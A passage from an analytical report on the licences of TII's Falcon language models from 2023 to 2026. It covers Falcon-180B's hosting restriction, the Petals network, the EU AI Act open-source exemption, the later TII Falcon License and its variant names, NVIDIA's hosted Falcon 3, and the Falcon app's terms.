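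The arrangement also predated the hosting limit. AWS announced in *Falcon 40B foundation model from TII available on SageMaker JumpStart* (9 June 2023) that customers could deploy Falcon-40B through the same service. That model's Apache licence put no limit on hosting. When AWS added Falcon-180B, it told customers that the TII licence and AUP applied.

AWS set up much of the system for its customers, so it might have needed a private licence on a broad reading of "managed services" in clause 9.1. Any rival with a similar service might have needed one too. Neither AWS nor TII has announced such a licence.

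AWS and TII worked closely together. CRN India's *Abu Dhabi based Technology Innovation Institute Trains its LLM, Falcon 40B model* describes how AWS helped TII reduce interruptions to Falcon-40B's training, and an AWS manager quoted by Zawya spoke of "working in tandem" with TII on Falcon-180B. This is evidence of a technical and promotional partnership, but not of an exclusive deal. The hosting limit would have favoured AWS if TII had refused permission to companies that sold shared access, or had charged them heavily, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

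### The Petals case

The same rule affected Petals, the volunteer network whose developers could not reach TII by email, even though the project had nothing to sell. Each volunteer's computer loads a few of the model's layers, and a user's request passes from computer to computer until it has gone through every layer. In the post asking TII for permission, justheuristic explained that the developers wanted people to be able to experiment with Falcon-180B from a laptop. This required an API, because researchers control the model through their own Python programs.

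Petals fits most of clause 9.1 because it offers many people access to one shared copy of the model, through an interface for inference and fine-tuning. It is less clear who the host would be, since no volunteer runs the whole model and the developers who publish the software may not run any of it. TII seems to have written the clause for a single company and its customers, and did not say how it applies when hundreds of people each host a small part.

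The later record does not show that TII ever answered the developers. A later version of the Petals documentation advertised "Falcon (40B+)" for the Python interface and gave a speed of up to four tokens per second for Falcon-180B, which was twice the speed at launch and described as enough for "chatbots and interactive apps". The developers evidently kept running the model, but the documentation doesn't mention permission from TII or make clear whether the Python interface ever included Falcon-180B.

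Petals also let groups set up a private network among people they trust. A research team that pooled its own computers this way would have had a better case, because its members might not count as "third party users". But scientists from several universities who pooled their computers would have faced the same uncertainty, since the licence does not define a third party.

### The open-source exemption in EU law

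In the European Union, whether a licence counts as open source can have legal consequences. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of them. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the exemption.

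A provider that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on its model. If it is based outside the EU, as TII is, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law.

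To qualify, a provider must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must not charge for any of this. The Commission lists four kinds of restriction that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on distributing the model;
- extra licensing requirements for services above a certain number of users;
- requirements to obtain "separate commercial licences for specific use cases".

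The Commission says a licence should generally permit any use, but may contain "specific, safety-oriented terms" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

The Commission does not discuss Falcon in this part of the guidelines, so applying it to TII's licence requires inference. Section 9 closely resembles the fourth disqualifying restriction, because a company that wants to sell shared access needs a separate licence from TII. Section 9 is broader than the Commission's example because it also covers free services. TII's right to charge hosts could also count as monetisation, for which the Commission gives the example of a model that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use or for use above a certain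 scale.

The AUP has a better chance of passing, though probably not in full. A ban on exploiting children clearly addresses a serious risk, but a ban on disparaging others does not seem to, and a rule against harming any "living being" does not seem specific enough. TII can also rewrite the policy, so a regulator could not assume that future restrictions would be proportionate.

The exemption is not available for models with "systemic risk", but the size of Falcon-180B's training run would not trigger that category automatically. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Almazrouei and colleagues put the computation at 43,500 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day:

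43,500 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the licence is the more likely obstacle to an exemption, most likely because of its hosting limit. The Commission's approach resembles Tarkowski's in that it leaves room for some limits on harmful use but not for a separate licence that protects the developer's commercial interests. The Open Source Definition allows neither kind of restriction.

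## The licences of Falcon 2, Falcon 3 and later models, 2024 to 2026

TII dropped the hosting limit from its next licence, published in May 2024 for a much smaller model, Falcon 2 11B, and left it out of the two licences that followed. Companies can therefore offer these later models through a shared API without asking TII, but the limit still applies to Falcon-180B. All three later licences keep the AUP, so every user still has to follow the four prohibitions.

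### What TII removed in 2024

TII reused most of the Falcon-180B licence for Falcon 2 11B but deleted everything connected with hosting. The largest cut was Section 9, which had required a separate licence for anyone offering the model to outsiders through an API. TII also removed the definitions used only in Section 9 and the clause, which contained a wrong section number, that had required distributors to pass on the hosting restriction.

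In a smaller change, TII promises free use to everyone in the Falcon 2 licence. The 2023 text had made an exception for approved hosts, the only users TII could have charged under it.

TII also shortened the introductory note, cutting the 2023 warnings about unusual terms and hosted services and keeping only the acknowledgement of Apache 2.0. Readers could more easily mistake the licence for Apache 2.0, which has no equivalent of the AUP.

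The other substantive terms did not change. Users must comply with the latest version of the AUP, which TII may update without notifying them, and anyone who publicly describes a derivative must credit TII. The licence still does not choose a governing law or state what happens to a user's permission after a breach of the AUP.

In August 2024, TII used the same text for Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model built on an alternative to the usual transformer design, and changed little except the name. One definition looks careless because it describes "Falcon Mamba 7B" as "TII's Falcon large language models", as if the name covered the whole family. This probably has no practical effect, because the definition covers only models that TII first released under that licence.

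TII gave no reason in the new licences or policies for dropping the hosting limit, and no public explanation is known. Model size may have been one reason. Falcon-180B needed data-centre hardware, whereas some of the Falcon 3 models of December 2024 could run on a laptop, according to Capacity Media's *Falcon 3*. If customers can easily run a model themselves, the right to sell hosted access to it is worth less. TII may also have wanted API providers to offer its models, which the 2023 rule discouraged. Size alone does not explain the later licences, since TII did not restore the limit in 2025 for a model with 34 billion parameters.

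### A reusable licence for Falcon 3

Until December 2024, TII had written a separate licence for each new release. That month it introduced the TII Falcon License with Falcon 3. This licence covers any "Relevant Model", defined as an AI model to which someone has applied the licence, as shown by a copyright notice in a standard form. TII can therefore license its next model just by attaching the notice.

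The rest of the text closely follows the Falcon 2 licence, except for the wording of the credit. A developer who announces a fine-tuned version must now state that it "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". The earlier licences required the phrase "Falcon LLM technology". The new wording also suits models other than language models, such as speech recognisers.

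TII's power to change the AUP matters more when models share a licence, because a single new prohibition would apply to every model that carries the notice. A company that had built products on several of these models would have to check them all at once.

TII also stopped numbering the licence. The notices for the earlier models referred to "Version 1.0" of a named licence, but the new notice refers only to the "TII Falcon License" and links to TII's website for a copy. If TII posted a revised text under the same name, the notice would not show which text came with a particular download. A revision could not withdraw permission TII had already given, but users might have to prove what the earlier terms were, so it would be sensible to keep a dated copy.

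The AUP's four prohibitions have not changed. TII publishes four versions of the AUP on its policy page, one each for Falcon-180B, Falcon 2 11B, Falcon Mamba 7B and the models under the TII Falcon License. They differ only in the names of the models and licences.

Each licence binds users to the "latest version" of the policy on TII's website, but TII has four policies. If it tightened only the December 2024 policy, it could be unclear whether the stricter version applied to Falcon 2 users. It probably would not, because each policy refers to the models under one licence, but the definition of the AUP does not rule it out.

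### NVIDIA's hosted Falcon 3

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a service that the 2023 hosting rule would have restricted. Its page *falcon3-7b-instruct*, last updated in May 2025, gives developers an API for Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter version of Falcon 3 that TII trained to follow instructions. The page's sample code sends a request to the model on NVIDIA's servers.

Customers of this service get access to the model itself, not to a product that uses it in the background. Section 9 of the Falcon-180B licence would have required NVIDIA to apply to TII for permission, even to offer the service as a free trial. The TII Falcon License has no such requirement. NVIDIA and TII may still have made a private agreement, so the service does not prove that NVIDIA relied on the public licence alone.

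NVIDIA credits TII in the exact words that the December 2024 licence prescribes. It also applies its own API Trial Terms of Service to the service and its own Community Model License to use of the model. Unlike TII, NVIDIA limits the model to research and development. TII's licence allows distributors to set different terms for their own versions, and NVIDIA describes its version as "NVIDIA-optimized".

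It is less clear how the AUP applies to NVIDIA's customers. TII requires distributors to include the AUP's restrictions as enforceable terms in their own agreements, but NVIDIA links to TII's licence only under "Additional Information". That link may not meet the requirement unless NVIDIA's own terms contain equivalent restrictions. NVIDIA could also argue that offering an API is not distribution, which TII's licence still does not settle.

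NVIDIA later added Falcon-H1, a newer TII model, to its inference microservices, which are ready-made packages for running models. Middle East AI News' *Falcon-H1 LLM joins NVIDIA's inference microservice* describes deploying it with standard tools such as Docker. A company that runs such a package on its own servers has a dedicated copy, which TII allowed even for Falcon-180B.

### Several names for the same licence

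The licence for a later Falcon model may be hard to find. Aletihad (2024), an Abu Dhabi news outlet, reported that Falcon 2 came under the "TII Falcon License 2.0", and the model's documentation page, or model card, used the same name. TII's terms page has no licence with that title. The legal text is called the "Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0", where the "2" is part of the model's name and "1.0" is the version of the licence.

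In 2024, the Hugging Face download page for TII's *falcon-11B* listed the licence as "unknown", and the licence file contained only a link to a staging site, a test version of TII's website. Anyone who redistributed these files unchanged would have given recipients that link instead of the copy of the licence that TII requires.

The December 2024 licence has even more names. TII itself headed one copy of the AUP "TII Falcon 3 License", although the policy below that heading refers to the "TII Falcon License".

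| Title in the legal text | Date | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0 | May 2024 | TII Falcon License 2.0 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B TII License Version 1.0 | August 2024 | None found |
| TII Falcon License | December 2024 | TII Falcon 3 License, Falcon-LLM License, Falcon LLM license, Falcon TII License |

"Falcon-LLM License" is the most misleading of these names, because TII called its May 2023 royalty licence the "TII Falcon LLM License". A developer who searched for the licence name given on a 2025 model card could find the old text and conclude that TII wanted 10% of their revenue above $1 million.

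### Which licence covers the models of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, TII launched Falcon-H1, a family of models with 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. TII's *Falcon-H1* states that the models are under the TII Falcon License, while the model card for one of them, *Falcon-H1-7B-Base*, gives the licence as "Falcon-LLM License". These are almost certainly the same licence, since Hugging Face uses a similar label for Falcon 3.

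The evidence for Falcon Arabic, which TII launched at the same time, is less direct. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* reported that all Falcon models were open source and available under the TII Falcon License. That is probably true of Falcon Arabic, but it is wrong for some older models, such as Falcon-7B, which TII's *Falcon Models* lists under Apache 2.0.

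Falcon H1R 7B, a later model designed for reasoning, also seems to come under the December 2024 licence. The Decoder called the model's licence the "Falcon LLM license", and Aletihad (2026) called it the "Falcon TII License".

None of these models returned to plain Apache 2.0. TII labelled *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* "apache-2.0" in the first entry of its file history, but the documentation file contained nothing else at that point, so the label was probably a placeholder. TII later replaced it with "falcon-llm-license".

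The licences of the models introduced in October 2026 are less certain. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic on 6 October, and *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech recognition model the next day. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) covered both, along with a model that extracts Arabic text from images, but did not name a licence for any of them.

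According to Al Bayan, TII built Falcon-Emirati on an Arabic version of Falcon-H1 and planned to offer it through its Falcon Chat platform. The TII Falcon License would be the natural choice for the weights, but building on Falcon-H1 does not oblige TII to use that licence. People who use the model only through Falcon Chat do not need a licence for the weights.

The disagreement over the term "open source" has continued. Aletihad described Falcon H1R 7B as open source, while the OSAI Index lists Falcon-H1's licence as "not an open license". The licence is not open by the standard definition, because the AUP still rules out some purposes. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI also requires training code, and the index lists none for Falcon-H1.

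Removing the hosting limit may matter more under the EU's AI Act, because the limit was the most likely obstacle to the open-source exemption. The main remaining doubt is whether the AUP's broad bans, such as the one on disparaging others, count as proportionate safety terms.

### Falcon-180B's terms in 2026

Falcon-180B remains under its 2023 licence. TII still publishes that licence alongside the later ones, with the hosting section intact, and still states in its FAQ that providers need a specific licence to sell access to shared copies.

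The December 2024 licence applies only to models that carry its notice, so it did not automatically replace the older terms. TII could re-release Falcon-180B under the newer licence, but there is no sign that it has. A cloud company can therefore sell API access to the largest Falcon-H1 model without asking TII, but needs permission to do the same with Falcon-180B.

### The Falcon app

TII set much stricter rules for its Falcon mobile app, whose terms took effect on 3 November 2025. Each user needs an account, so TII can block people who break the rules.

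| Subject | TII Falcon License, for weights | Falcon app terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to outputs | TII claims none | TII claims all rights, but lets users use the outputs under its terms |
| Competing services | No ban | Users may not use the app to create, train or improve them |
| Commercial use | Allowed without charge | Users may not resell, sublicense or commercially exploit the app |
| Ending access | Copyright permission is irrevocable, subject to the licence's terms | TII may suspend or end access without notice if it believes a user broke the terms or poses a risk |
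| Governing law | None chosen | Law of the United Arab Emirates |

The claim to outputs affects ordinary users as well as companies. If a student writes a short story with the app, any rights in the generated text belong to TII under the terms, although the student may use it. TII makes no such claim if the student produces the same story by running Falcon 3 on a laptop.

The app terms also prohibit far more conduct than the AUP. They ban impersonation, malware, attempts to bypass safety systems, obscene or hateful material, and content that promotes self-harm, terrorism or discrimination. They also protect other people's privacy rights and include an instruction not to rely on the app for legal, medical or financial advice. TII left privacy, discrimination and medical advice out of the AUP in 2023 and has not added them since.

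TII incorporates its other online Falcon terms into the app's terms, but does not say which prevail if they conflict. The sensible reading is that the app terms govern the app and the weight licences govern downloaded models. On that reading, a company that wants to train a rival model on Falcon's outputs may not get them from the app, but may download Falcon 3 and generate them itself, as long as it follows the AUP.
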